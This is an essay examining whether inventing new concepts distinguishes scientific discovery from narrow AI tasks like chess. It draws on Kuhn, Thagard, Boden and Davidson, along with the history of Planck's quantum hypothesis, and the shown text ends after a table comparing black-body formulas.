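# Is inventing new concepts what separates scientific discovery from chess and image recognition?

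## The argument that discovery differs from chess and image recognition

Artificial intelligence has had its clearest successes on single tasks. Programs play chess better than any person, sort photographs by what they show, translate between languages and predict the shapes of proteins. A program built or trained for one kind of task or one subject is a narrow system, however well it does the task. General intelligence is the ability to learn and reason across most of the subjects and tasks that people handle.

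Some writers hold that narrow systems cannot make the greatest scientific discoveries, because those discoveries change the concepts scientists use to state their problems. Before 1900, physicists did not treat energy as coming in discrete packets, or quanta, and before the 1960s, geologists did not divide the Earth's outer shell into moving plates. A chess program faces no such change, because the pieces and the way to win are the same in every game.

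### The precedent of chess

People once made a similar claim about chess, and it turned out to be false. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon chose the game partly because most people thought skilful play required thinking. He wrote that a good chess program would force them either to admit that a machine might think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking". In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and that it might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

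In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. It was Kasparov's first match loss, according to Chabris in *Brave New Chess World*. Deep Blue had no general intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis already thought Hofstadter's guess had been refuted by a machine "built on the narrowest possible principles" when he wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after Kasparov had won an earlier match in 1996. Deep Blue could not answer a question such as whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. It could only produce a next move, but its moves were extraordinarily good. Hofstadter took the second of Shannon's choices, saying in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* (1996), "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

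Optimists also made poor predictions, at least about dates. Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he later admitted that he had not expected brute calculation to close the gap. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalled telling his students a year before the match that computers were many years from challenging the best players.

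Hofstadter inferred that because people need broad understanding to play chess well, a machine would need it too. That inference failed for chess, but its failure doesn't show that the same inference is wrong about science. Davis thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, that a reasoner who can step outside a game and look at it from above has powers that other reasoners lack. He credited Kasparov's 1996 win to this ability, though it was not enough for Kasparov to win a year later. But anyone who now says of science what people used to say of chess needs to explain what science has that chess lacks. The usual answer is the change of concepts.

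### The five premises

Three terms make the argument easier to state. A system's output space is the set of all answers it can give. Its objective is the measure of success it is built to improve. Its hypothesis space is the set of all theories or models it can represent and choose among. For a program that looks for laws in measurements, the hypothesis space might be every formula it can write with a given set of symbols.

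1. In chess, translation and image recognition, people fix the possible outputs and the measure of success before the system runs.
2. Some scientific discoveries change the concepts in which outputs and success are stated.
3. A system built with fixed outputs and a fixed objective cannot make such a change.
4. The benefits that people hope for from automated science depend on discoveries of this kind.
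5. What makes such a change possible is general intelligence.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that systems like chess programs cannot make concept-changing discoveries. Premise 4 makes that conclusion matter in practice, because without it a narrow system might make no such discoveries and still produce the cures and materials people want. Premise 5 does not follow from the others. Even if fixed outputs and a fixed objective do prevent conceptual change, a system that worked only in chemistry but could revise its own chemical terms would avoid that limit without being general.

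### What "fixed" can mean

The word "fixed" in premises 1 and 3 can describe the outputs, the objective or the internal representation, meaning the features a system uses to represent its subject while working out an answer. In practice, one of these can be fixed while the others are not.

| System | Outputs | Internal representation | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program of Shannon's design | The legal moves, about 30 in a typical position | Fixed: the programmer chooses the features | Fixed: win, or failing that draw |
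| Image classifier with 1,000 classes | 1,000 labels | Learned in training | Fixed: agree with the labels people gave |
| Neural translator | Any sentence in the target language | Learned in training | Fixed in training: match human translations. In use, readers judge quality |
| Language model | Any text | Learned in training | Fixed in training: predict the next piece of text, then earn good ratings or pass checks. In use, the user sets the task |

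Shannon's design is the one case where all three are fixed. His program looks a few moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will reply as well as possible, and scores the positions it reaches with a formula whose main terms are

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

Δ means White's figure minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns; D, S and I are the numbers of three kinds of weak pawn; and M is the number of moves available to a side. Shannon called his weights of 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates. The program cannot add other features of a position that matter. Later engines removed this limit. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned its own internal features by playing against itself, while the legal moves and the goal stayed fixed.

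The image classifier fits premise 1 just as well, provided the premise concerns only outputs and objective. When given an image of an animal that belongs to none of its 1,000 classes, it still returns one of the 1,000 labels, because it has no output for indicating that the list is incomplete.

Translation fits much less well. A translator that builds sentences from 30,000 word-pieces can produce about 10⁸⁹ different strings of twenty pieces, and the full set is unlimited because sentences have no maximum length. Most strings are gibberish, but the rest include sentences nobody has written and words nobody has used. Success is also loosely defined. Shannon listed translation among tasks whose solutions vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. People do fix the measure used in training in advance, but it is a proxy for what a reader wants.

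The looseness becomes a problem for the whole argument when it is applied to a language model. The set of all texts contains every paper that ever introduced a new concept, including Einstein's 1905 papers, so the model's output space does not exclude new concepts. Premise 3 concerns systems with both fixed outputs and a fixed objective, so as it stands it does not apply to such a model. Extending it to language models requires arguing that the training objective makes such a paper too unlikely to appear, or that the model could not tell it from nonsense if it did. Either may be true, but both are claims about how well a system searches and judges, and they need a kind of evidence that the 1,000-label case does not.

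### The easy problem and the hard problem

Battleday and Gershman (2024) give the most careful recent defence of premises 1 to 3 in *Artificial intelligence for science*. They divide research into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". The easy problem is optimisation. A scientist specifies the input, the output and a loss function (a formula for how far an answer falls short), gathers data, and lets an algorithm improve the score. This may take years of engineering, but it is "easy" in the sense that everyone knows from the start what needs improving. The hard problem is to come up with the optimisation problem in the first place. On their account, Einstein differed from his colleagues in finding a better problem to solve rather than in being better at optimisation.

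Battleday and Gershman's most impressive example of the easy problem is AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure. Its input is a protein's chain of amino acids, along with similar chains from other organisms. Its output is a set of coordinates for the protein's atoms, and the loss function mainly penalises their distance from the true positions. The network learns its own increasingly abstract description of the protein, so its internal representation is not fixed. Battleday and Gershman credit it with cutting the typical error from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres. They also point to a step before training, in which people reformulated the problem. The original puzzle was how a chain moves, over time, into its folded shape, but the team chose to predict only the final shape because sequence data were plentiful and suited the available methods.

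An older program, STAHLp, shows more clearly how programmers can build a change of concepts into a program's set-up. Written in 1986, it "discovers" oxygen from two beliefs of the 1770s: that mercury consists of its calx (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought metals gave off when heated, and that the calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. The program derives a contradiction and repairs it with the smallest change, adding the gas to mercury's side of the first belief, so that mercury and the gas together yield the calx and phlogiston. But chemists in continental Europe did not then think that air could enter into compounds, and Lavoisier had to break with them on that point. He also had to turn the principle that matter never vanishes in a reaction into a working tool before he could balance an equation with it. STAHLp's programmers supplied both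 ideas before the program ran, through an input format that allows a gas to be an ingredient and a test for contradictions that assumes matter is conserved.

This is good evidence for premise 1, and it makes premise 2 concrete. It is weaker support for premise 3, because Battleday and Gershman write about the algorithms of their day and propose studying how scientists formulate problems so that engineers can build systems that do the same.

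They also argue that the hard problem is not limited to scientific revolutions, because any first-year graduate student looking for a topic faces it. On this view, it occurs throughout what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, which is work inside an accepted framework. This helps premise 4, since far more of science then depends on the hard problem. But it also makes the argument less clear, because a student can pose a new and worthwhile question entirely in existing terms, and a machine that failed to do so would be failing at something other than inventing concepts.

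### Wolf's essay and its successors

The best-known popular version of this argument is *The Einstein AI model*, a March 2025 essay by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. Wolf was responding to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. He replied that current methods will produce "a country of yes-men on servers". Wolf had been an excellent student and then a mediocre researcher, and he thinks the two are connected because exams reward the answers examiners expect, while breakthroughs come from asking questions nobody has thought or dared to ask. He thinks language models mostly fill gaps between things people already know.

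Wolf compares scientific discovery with Go, a harder game than chess. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo astonished experts with move 37 of a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Wolf still considers the move a top student's answer to a question defined by the rules. He argues that the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent Go. He made the point again in June 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that the scientific counterpart of inventing the game is asking truly original questions.

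Wolf is also the clearest source for premise 4. He estimates that there are perhaps one or two paradigm shifts a year and says they account for most of a century's progress, a point on which he and Amodei agree. He offers no measurement to support it, and his category is broad. Copernicus and special relativity clearly belong there, but he also includes the use of CRISPR, a bacterial immune mechanism, to edit genes. That was a major new use for a known mechanism, but it did not change biology's basic concepts. Even if discoveries in this broad sense account for most progress, it doesn't follow that the concept-changing ones described in premise 2 do.

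Wolf thinks the obstacle is the training objective. Developers reward models for agreeing with what people already believe, and he expects no revolutions "until we find a way to incentivize them" to do otherwise. He too is describing a limit of present training, and neither he nor Battleday and Gershman argue for premise 5. RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) comes closer to doing so. It classes AlphaFold and similar successes as "essentially computational" and holds that a new conceptual idea that people could grasp and build on would be much more conclusive evidence of understanding.

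People were still making the argument in the summer of 2026, though more cautiously. According to *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), the core objection is that language models recombine what they have learned, whereas special relativity required physicists to abandon the framework they had. The paper leaves open whether AI can make that kind of leap. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) attributes the gap to method. Physicists from Einstein to Higgs built theories around general principles and deduced consequences that experiments could refute, and the paper proposes a half-formal language in which machines might learn to do the same.

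### The reply that discovery is ordinary problem solving

Herbert Simon was the main proponent of an older, opposing view. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) argued that scientists use the same general processes as chess players choosing a move, searching selectively through possibilities and recognising familiar patterns. He explicitly extended this claim to finding problems and inventing new representations. His evidence came from programs and people that reproduced historical discoveries. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, Simon reports that four of fourteen college students found Kepler's third law when given his planetary data without being told what the data were.

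Battleday and Gershman answer that this is a logic of solving problems once someone has supplied the problem and its basic terms. The dispute is therefore about whether a machine can search among representations that no person has laid out for it. Recent work in Simon's tradition has not settled this. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) treats discovery as a sequence of searches over hypotheses or designs, but limits this definition to problems that can take that form. It also notes that Bayesian optimisation, a standard way of choosing the next experiment, still needs a representation of the design space.

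The reply also draws on history. Simon held that discovery is incremental, with each step starting from everything that went before. On that view, scientific revolutions are rarer and more gradual than they are usually portrayed. A commentary on Wolf's essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly sides with Wolf but includes some examples that support Simon's view: quantum mechanics took thousands of physicists besides the famous dozen, and relativity might have been neglected for decades without Arthur Eddington's measurements at the 1919 solar eclipse.

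## What counts as a change of concepts

Premise 2 holds that some discoveries change the concepts scientists use to state problems and judge success. Many important discoveries do not, so testing the premise requires a way to tell the two apart. A science's representational vocabulary is the set of basic terms, variables or features it uses to describe its subject. Conceptual change, in the broadest sense, is any addition or revision to that vocabulary, even a single new term. A theory also has an ontology, which consists of the kinds of things that exist if the theory is true and the way it sorts them. Ontology change is a stronger form of conceptual change, in which scientists move known things into different kinds or start sorting them by a different principle.

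### Kuhn's revolutions

The best-known account of such changes is Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In what Kuhn calls normal science, researchers share a framework of concepts, problems and standards. They model their work on past achievements and solve the puzzles these leave open. When they meet anomalies that nobody can fit into the framework, a crisis may follow, in which they loosen the rules and argue about fundamentals. The crisis ends in a revolution, or paradigm shift, if they adopt a new framework.

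These stages describe how a community behaves but don't identify what makes a change revolutionary. Under the book's test, a development is normal if it only adds to knowledge and revolutionary if it requires scientists to give up something they believed. This test is too loose because scientists can give up a belief without changing their concepts. When astronomers stopped believing in Vulcan, a supposed planet inside Mercury's orbit, the word "planet" kept its meaning.

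In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) offered a sharper test by defining a revolution as a development that requires a local change of taxonomy, the system by which a science sorts things into kinds. He was concerned with kind terms, roughly the nouns that can follow "a" or "an", and his no-overlap principle holds that two kinds cannot share members unless one contains the other. The principle allows all dogs to be mammals, but it does not allow anything to be both a dog and a cat. If people came across an animal that seemed to be both, they would have to redraw part of the classification rather than just coin a word for it. Kuhn's more realistic example is the duck-billed platypus.

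Kuhn's main scientific example is the word "planet". Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicans both counted Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn as planets. The Ptolemaic list also included the Sun and Moon, while the Copernican list included the Earth instead. Since neither list contains the other, one classification can't include both as kinds. Kuhn concluded that "planets travel around the sun" and "planets travel around the earth" differ in more than fact, because they are about different sets of bodies.

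Kuhn's principle is too strong as he stated it. Some dogs are pets and some are not, and many pets are cats, yet "dog" and "pet" are both good kind terms. The principle seems to work only for terms that compete within one classification, such as the names of animal species. The planets example meets this condition, because both groups of astronomers were classifying heavenly bodies.

Kuhn also insisted that these changes are always local. Two vocabularies must overlap substantially, or nobody could learn one starting from the other, and scientists could not evaluate a proposal that required new kinds. McDonough (2003) dates the focus on kind terms to the last fifteen years of Kuhn's career. McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's claim was local from the start, though many readers have taken the later focus as a retreat.

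### Thagard's degrees of change

Kuhn's test gives a yes or a no. The philosopher Paul Thagard thought that conceptual change comes in degrees, and in *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992) he ranked them. He pictured a science's concepts as a network with four main types of link. A concept can be a kind of another (a canary is a kind of bird) or a part of another (a beak is part of a bird). A rule can connect two concepts (canaries are yellow), and an object can be an instance of a concept (Tweety is a canary). Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022), in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*, give his list from mildest to most radical, merging his separate entries for weak and strong rules:

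1. Adding an instance: that blob in the distance is a whale.
2. Adding a rule: whales eat sardines.
3. Adding a part: whales have spleens.
4. Adding a kind-link: a dolphin is a kind of whale.
5. Adding a concept: "narwhal" or "sound wave".
6. Collapsing a distinction, as Darwin did with species and varieties.
7. Reorganising the hierarchy, for example by moving a concept to another branch, as Darwin did when he put humans among the animals.
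8. Changing the principle of classification, which Thagard called tree switching. Darwin stopped grouping organisms by their form and grouped them by descent.

Grades 1 and 2 leave the vocabulary unchanged. Grades 3 and 4 can also leave it unchanged, when they link existing terms, but new parts often bring new terms, as atoms did. Grade 5 is the simplest form of conceptual change, and grades 6 to 8 are ontology change. Thagard describes the list as only "roughly ordered" by severity, in a passage reproduced in ISSS's *Conceptual Changes (Thagard)*, a page of quotations.

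Thagard (1990) argued that conceptual change involves more than belief revision. Formal theories of belief revision describe how a reasoner should add and drop sentences while staying consistent. In the 1992 book, Thagard challenged logicians by claiming that these theories could handle only grades 1 and 2. Bozdag and De Benedetto responded with a system that revises networks of concepts instead of sets of sentences. It combines the new structure with the old one and adds the links that follow. For example, if orcas are mammals and mammals are animals, it adds the link that orcas are animals. It then finds the largest consistent parts of the result, keeps whatever the most preferred of them have in common, and repeats this until the whole is consistent. They prove that the procedure always finishes.

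Consistency here requires each concept to have only one path to the top of the hierarchy, so an orca cannot be under both "fish" and "mammal". This rule is very close to Kuhn's no-overlap principle, stated for trees.

The system covers every grade except tree switching. This answers Thagard about revising concepts, but not about inventing them. Someone has to supply the new structure and an order of preference, so "orca" has to be in the input before the system can find a place for it. Tree switching is out of reach because it can leave the links unchanged. Birds and mammals remained groups after Darwin, but belonging to one came to mean sharing an ancestor, a change that a diagram of the links alone would not show.

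### Transforming a conceptual space

In *The Creative Mind*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden draws a related distinction between three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted conceptual space, meaning a field's rules for what counts as an intelligible idea. Transformational creativity changes those rules. By these definitions, AlphaGo's move 37 was exploratory, while inventing Go would be closer to transformational.

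The boundary between exploring and transforming is less firm than it looks. Schapiro, Black and Varshney note in *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) that Geraint Wiggins defined transformational creativity in 2006 as exploring a space of rule systems. That is close to Simon's view of discovery, and Battleday and Gershman's reply to Simon could also be made here, since someone still has to supply the space of rule systems.

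Schapiro and colleagues try to make transformation exact. They start from a language L, the set of all strings that could express a scientific idea. A constraint is a subset of L, namely the strings it permits. A conceptual space is a finite graph whose points are constraints, with an arrow from u to v when u ⊆ v, so that nothing can satisfy u without satisfying v. The graph has no loops. Points with no outgoing arrows are axioms, and all the others are rules. The central definition gives each point a transformative potential:

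T(v) = |depends(v)|

Here depends(v) is the set of points from which a path of arrows leads to v. In a simplified version of their astronomical example, Ptolemaic predictions of planetary positions depend on a model of circles moving on circles. The model depends on two axioms: that the Earth is stationary at the centre, and that heavenly motion is uniform and circular. Each axiom has a potential of 2, the model has 1 and the predictions have 0.

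Their theorem is that if a space contains any rules, the point with the greatest potential is an axiom. This follows almost directly from the definitions. Every rule R depends on some other point u. R and everything that depends on it also depend on u, so u has at least one more dependent than R. Therefore no rule can have the greatest potential. The theorem doesn't mean that every axiom outranks every rule, since an axiom that nothing depends on has a potential of zero.

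Schapiro and colleagues' definition measures how much depends on an assumption, not whether concepts change. One of their examples is non-Euclidean geometry, where mathematicians replaced the axiom that exactly one parallel to a line passes through a given point outside it. The new axioms allow no parallels or more than one, but they can use the same words as the old axiom. Potential also measures only how many rules might need to change. Schapiro and colleagues expect their scheme to suit formal subjects such as mathematics best, and they do not claim to reconstruct how any scientist reached a discovery.

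The formalism bears directly on the argument about narrow systems because its language L never changes, and every transformed space is a new selection from the same strings. Even the most radical transformation therefore takes place inside a fixed output space, as it would in a language model.

### Seven cases

The table places seven well-known episodes on Thagard's list. Several of the placings are open to argument.

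| Case | What changed | Grade | Ontology change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune (1846) | One more planet | 1: instance added | No |
| Vulcan (1859) | One more supposed planet, later abandoned | 1: instance added, then removed | No |
| Kepler's ellipses (1609) | The shape of planetary paths | 2: rule replaced | No |
| The Earth as a planet (1543) | The Earth joined the planets; the Sun and Moon left | 7: hierarchy reorganised | Yes |
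| Oxygen (1770s and 1780s) | A new substance; metals became simple and their calxes compound | 5 and 7: concept added, hierarchy reorganised | Yes |
| Darwin's classification by descent (1859) | What makes organisms belong together | 8: principle changed | Yes |
| Mass in Newton and in Einstein | The laws of motion and, on some definitions, the quantity itself | At least 2 | Disputed |

Urbain Le Verrier proposed two unseen planets, Neptune and Vulcan, without introducing a new kind of object. He calculated where a planet must be to account for irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and observers found Neptune close to that place. He later proposed Vulcan to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever confirmed a sighting of it, and it does not exist. Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity, a new theory of space, time and gravity. Astronomers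 could not tell from the anomalies alone that one could be explained by another planet while the other required new concepts.

Kepler's ellipses are harder to classify. Greek mathematicians had studied the ellipse, and the same bodies counted as planets before and after Kepler, so on Thagard's list he replaced a rule. Schapiro and colleagues count elliptical orbits among the new axioms of sun-centred astronomy, which makes Kepler's change transformational. Both classifications are reasonable, but they answer different questions, and premise 2 is about whether the terms changed. A discovery with a low grade can still be hard to make, as Kepler's was, because astronomers had relied on circular motion for nearly two thousand years.

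Reclassifying the Earth as a planet may belong above grade 7. "Planet" used to mean a body that wanders against the fixed stars and came to mean a body that circles the Sun, so one could argue that the principle of classification changed as well.

The history of oxygen shows why a new word is not enough for ontology change. Joseph Priestley isolated the gas and named it "dephlogisticated air", but he kept the old classification of substances, in which a metal was a compound of its calx and phlogiston. Lavoisier reversed this relationship by treating the metal as a simple substance and the calx as a compound containing the metal.

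Darwin's case is the clearest, because his work included all three of the highest grades.

Mass fits Thagard's list badly, since the list deals with kinds and parts and mass is a quantity. Newton's momentum is p = mv. In relativity it becomes p = mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is an object's speed and c is the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light the formulas differ by about half a per cent, and at nine tenths the relativistic value is about 2.3 times Newton's. On this reading, the rule for momentum changed and m stayed the same. But some older textbooks included the square root in the mass, which then grows with speed, so whether the concept changed appears to depend partly on a choice of definition. There is still a case for ontology change, because on either definition mass is no longer Newton's "quantity of matter". A gas has slightly more mass when hot than when cold, though it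 contains no more matter. The case is stronger for time, because the interval between two events is the same for all observers in Newton's physics but depends on the observer's motion in Einstein's.

### Whether a new scheme can be translated

Premise 2 would be best supported if scientists before a revolution could not even express what scientists say after it. Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend seemed to claim something like this in 1962, when they both described successive theories as "incommensurable". In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalled that they had meant that terms such as "mass" or "element" often change meaning with the theory, and that when this happens, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

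The most influential objection came from Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. He proposed that people have different conceptual schemes only if their languages cannot be translated into each other, and he first considered the case where nothing can be translated. To say that strangers have a wholly different scheme, we would have to judge that what they say is largely true but untranslatable. But we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation, because an adequate theory of truth must state in our own words when each sentence of the language is true, which means translating it. If we could translate nothing, we would have no grounds for calling what the strangers said true, or even for calling it a language.

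Davidson then turned to partial failure. Suppose a friend with good eyesight sees a passing ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar type of two-masted sailing boat. He may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. We can decide only by assuming that he is right about most other things, and the evidence can leave both readings open. Davidson argued that scientific disagreement has the same structure, and that no principle forces us to attribute a difference to people's concepts rather than their beliefs. He added that Kuhn was "brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution" and did it in modern English.

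In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn answered by separating translation from interpretation. According to Melogno (2020), he introduced the distinction partly to meet Davidson's objection. A historian can interpret an old theory in a modern language, by learning what its terms meant and explaining them, without being able to translate it. In 1990 Kuhn added that this process "produces bilinguals, not translators". In an example he borrowed from the linguist John Lyons, French has several words for floor coverings, among them *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, but none of them covers exactly what English speakers mean by "mat". A French speaker can describe any particular cat on any particular mat, and can learn English, even though no single French sentence is true in all and only the cases where "the cat sat on the mat" is true. In *Esquemas y rudimentos*, Hernández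 Iglesias criticises Davidson on similar grounds without defending Kuhn's relativism, arguing that if all languages must be translatable into one another, it is hard to explain how people learn languages and how languages evolve.

The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Davidson accepted that local failures of translation make sense against a background of successful translation. By 1990, Kuhn claimed only local failures and thought such a background was necessary. The remaining dispute is over how much a local failure matters. Judging by the planets, it seems to matter less for what people can express than for how they reason. A modern reader can follow both lists in plain English, and could define "Ptolemaic planet" as any of seven named bodies. But nobody would now use that category to draw conclusions, because learning something about Mars gives no reason to expect the same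 of the Sun. Whether logic always allows an explicit definition like this is a separate question.

Davidson's point that the line between concepts and beliefs is vague still holds, and mass illustrates it well. But a vague line can have clear cases on both sides, and the Copernican planets and Darwin's classification are clear enough cases of conceptual change.

### The grade of change that the argument needs

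Premise 2 therefore holds in a modest form. Some discoveries change the kinds in which scientists state their answers, but the change is local, and people can explain the new kinds to those who lack them.

The part of the premise about success has weaker support. Kuhn thought scientists evaluate a statement in two steps. They first establish whether it can be true or false at all, which depends on their taxonomy. They then ask whether the evidence supports it, using something like the normal rules of evidence. If he was right, a revolution changes what scientists can assert more than how they test assertions. The Ptolemaic and Copernican systems, for example, both had to predict where planets would appear in the sky. Wray (2006), in *Kuhnian revolutions revisited*, reads Kuhn as requiring more of a revolution. On this reading, it must involve a change of taxonomy, begin in disappointment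 with existing practice, and be a dispute that shared standards cannot resolve. Changes that meet all three conditions would fully support the premise, but there are presumably fewer of them.

Read literally, premise 2 requires ontology change. A chemist who names a newly isolated gas can still ask every question chemists asked before. But after Lavoisier, nobody could sensibly ask how much phlogiston a metal contained, so the problems had changed as well as the answers.

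Premise 3 can use a lower grade. An image classifier with 1,000 labels can't add even one new concept, so it falls short of grade 5. But if the argument uses grade 5, a single narrow program that introduced a useful new term would count against it. Using grades 6 to 8 avoids that problem but makes premise 4 harder to defend, because its defenders must then show that the hoped-for cures and materials depend on reclassifications like those of Copernicus and Darwin. Wolf's example of CRISPR gene editing would not help them show this. The defenders must also use the same grade in both premises.

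## How quanta and plate tectonics entered science

Quanta and plate tectonics are the standard examples of premise 2. In some of the steps that led to each, scientists fitted a curve to data or recombined existing ideas. In others, they made a new measurement or introduced a new concept. The difference matters because narrow systems are already good at fitting data. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, argues that current AI excels at prediction within existing frameworks, and that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted those measurements perfectly without discovering radio. If a system can predict well without forming new concepts, the two histories should show which steps needed a new concept.

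### An unknown curve

Hot objects glow, and their colour shifts from red towards white as they get hotter. In 1859 the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff showed that the radiation at each frequency from a perfectly absorbing object, called a black body, depends only on its temperature, not its material. This meant that a single curve described the radiation from all black bodies at a given temperature, but Kirchhoff did not know its shape. Finding it was close to what Battleday and Gershman call an easy problem, since everyone knew what would count as success.

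The measurements were difficult because no natural material is perfectly black. Kirchhoff had pointed out that a closed cavity at a uniform temperature contains the same radiation that a black body emits, but experimenters took almost forty years to build one with a small opening to let the radiation out. *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues, 2000) traces this work to Germany's national measurement institute in Berlin, which was looking for a reliable standard of brightness while gas and electric lighting were competing. By the end of the 1890s, its physicists had an electrically heated cavity that reached about 1,500 °C and detectors that could register a change of about a ten-millionth of a degree.

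Wilhelm Wien's 1896 formula, in which intensity is proportional to ν³e^(−bν/T), fitted the early data. Here ν is the frequency, T is the absolute temperature and b is a constant found by experiment. In 1899 Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim saw deviations from the formula at long wavelengths, while Friedrich Paschen in Hannover found good agreement. Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum settled the disagreement in 1900. They reflected the radiation repeatedly off rock salt to isolate infrared light with a wavelength of about 51 micrometres, a hundred times that of green light. According to the Joint Quantum Institute's *Planck and the birth of quantum mechanics*, the intensity at that wavelength rose in proportion to the temperature, which contradicted Wien's formula.

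### Planck's formula of October 1900

Max Planck, a professor of theoretical physics in Berlin, learned of this result when Rubens visited him on Sunday, 7 October 1900. Planck found a new formula that evening and sent it to Rubens on a postcard. A day or two later, Rubens told him it agreed with the data.

Planck treated the matter in the cavity as a collection of tiny electrical oscillators, which he called resonators, each absorbing and emitting radiation at one frequency. Classical electrodynamics had already given him an equation for the energy density u of the radiation in terms of U, the average energy of a resonator at that frequency (c is the speed of light):

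u = (8πν²/c³)U

To find the curve, he therefore only needed to find U. He worked with the resonator's entropy S, because dS/dU = 1/T. Let R stand for −1/(d²S/dU²). Wien's formula, which held at high frequencies, makes R proportional to U, and Rubens's result at low frequencies makes it proportional to U². Planck in effect added the two:

R = BU + U²/C

Here B and C do not depend on U or T. Integrating gives

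U = BC/(e^(B/T) − 1)

Planck presented his law on 19 October, before anyone had interpreted it. The published report was three pages long and gave only the form of the function, with two undetermined constants (Carson 2000, *Steps to the Planck Function*).

This step was curve fitting. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon describes trying it out on several colleagues in applied mathematics over lunch. He told them he had data that followed a straight line at one end of the range and an exponential at the other, and asked for a single smooth function that would fit both ends. He didn't mention where the problem came from. By his account, most of them found one within minutes. The function is eˣ − 1, the denominator in Planck's law. At x = 0.1 it equals 0.105, close to x, and at x = 5 it equals 147.4, close to e⁵, which is 148.4.

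The trial was informal, and Simon's question had already simplified the problem. He gave his colleagues a single variable to work with and the behaviour at both ends of the curve, which experimenters had taken years to establish. Wien had made the single variable possible in 1893 by showing that the curve at one temperature determines the curve at every other. Still, the trial suggests that someone who had all this could take the October step without any new physical concept. Programs can do similar work. Djajadikerta reports that AI Feynman, which looks for the simplest equation that explains a data set, recovered all 100 equations in a test based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures, though people had chosen the variables.

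The formula also needed a constant that was not part of classical physics. *The black body law* (2022), a post on a research blog, explains that temperature, wavelength, the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant k (which converts temperature into energy) can combine in only one way to give an intensity, which is the long-wavelength law. Fitting the rest of the curve requires another constant with its own units. A program limited to the known constants would therefore fail, while one that could add a constant might succeed. But adding a constant does not amount to inventing the concept of a quantum, because Wien's b was already such a constant in 1896. In modern terms, b is h/k, where h is Planck's constant.

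### The energy elements of December 1900

Planck wanted to explain why his formula worked, and on 14 December he presented a derivation. It relied on a method from Ludwig Boltzmann, whose statistical approach Planck had long resisted. Planck had hoped to use electrodynamics alone to explain why heat flows in only one direction. According to Physics World's *Max Planck the reluctant revolutionary*, Boltzmann ended that hope in 1897 by showing that the laws of electrodynamics, like those of mechanics, do not distinguish past from future.

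In 1877 Boltzmann had calculated the entropy of a gas by counting the ways its molecules could share their energy. To make the energy countable, he divided it into small, equal elements. Planck did the same with N resonators and P elements of size ε. The number of ways to distribute the elements is

W = (N + P − 1)!/((N − 1)! P!)

With two resonators and three elements, W is 4, because the first resonator can have zero, one, two or three elements and the second gets the rest. Setting the total entropy equal to k ln W and again using dS/dU = 1/T gives

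U = ε/(e^(ε/kT) − 1)

This agrees with the October formula if ε is proportional to frequency, as Wien's result of 1893 requires. Planck wrote ε = hν and gave h as 6.55 × 10⁻²⁷ erg seconds, about 1 per cent below today's value.

The size of the elements had dropped out of Boltzmann's final formula, but Planck's elements had to keep a definite size. If ε shrinks to zero, U becomes kT, the classical value, which is the same at every frequency. The table compares the formulas for green light at roughly the temperature of the Sun's surface and for Rubens's infrared light in a furnace. Energies are in electronvolts (eV).

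| Setting | hν | Classical: kT | Wien: hν e^(−hν/kT) | Planck: hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,800 K, 500 nm | 2.48 | 0.50 | 0.0174 | 0.0175 |
| 1,500 K, 51 micrometres | 0.0243 | 0.129 | 0.020 | 0.117 |

In the first row, hν is 4.96 times kT. Since e^4.96 is about 143, Planck's value is 2.48/(143 − 1), or about 0.0175 eV. The classical value is almost 29 times too high, but Wien's is within 1 per cent. In the second row, the classical value is only about 10 per cent too high, while Wien's is too low by a factor of nearly six. Wien's formula therefore looked correct until physicists could measure the far infrared.

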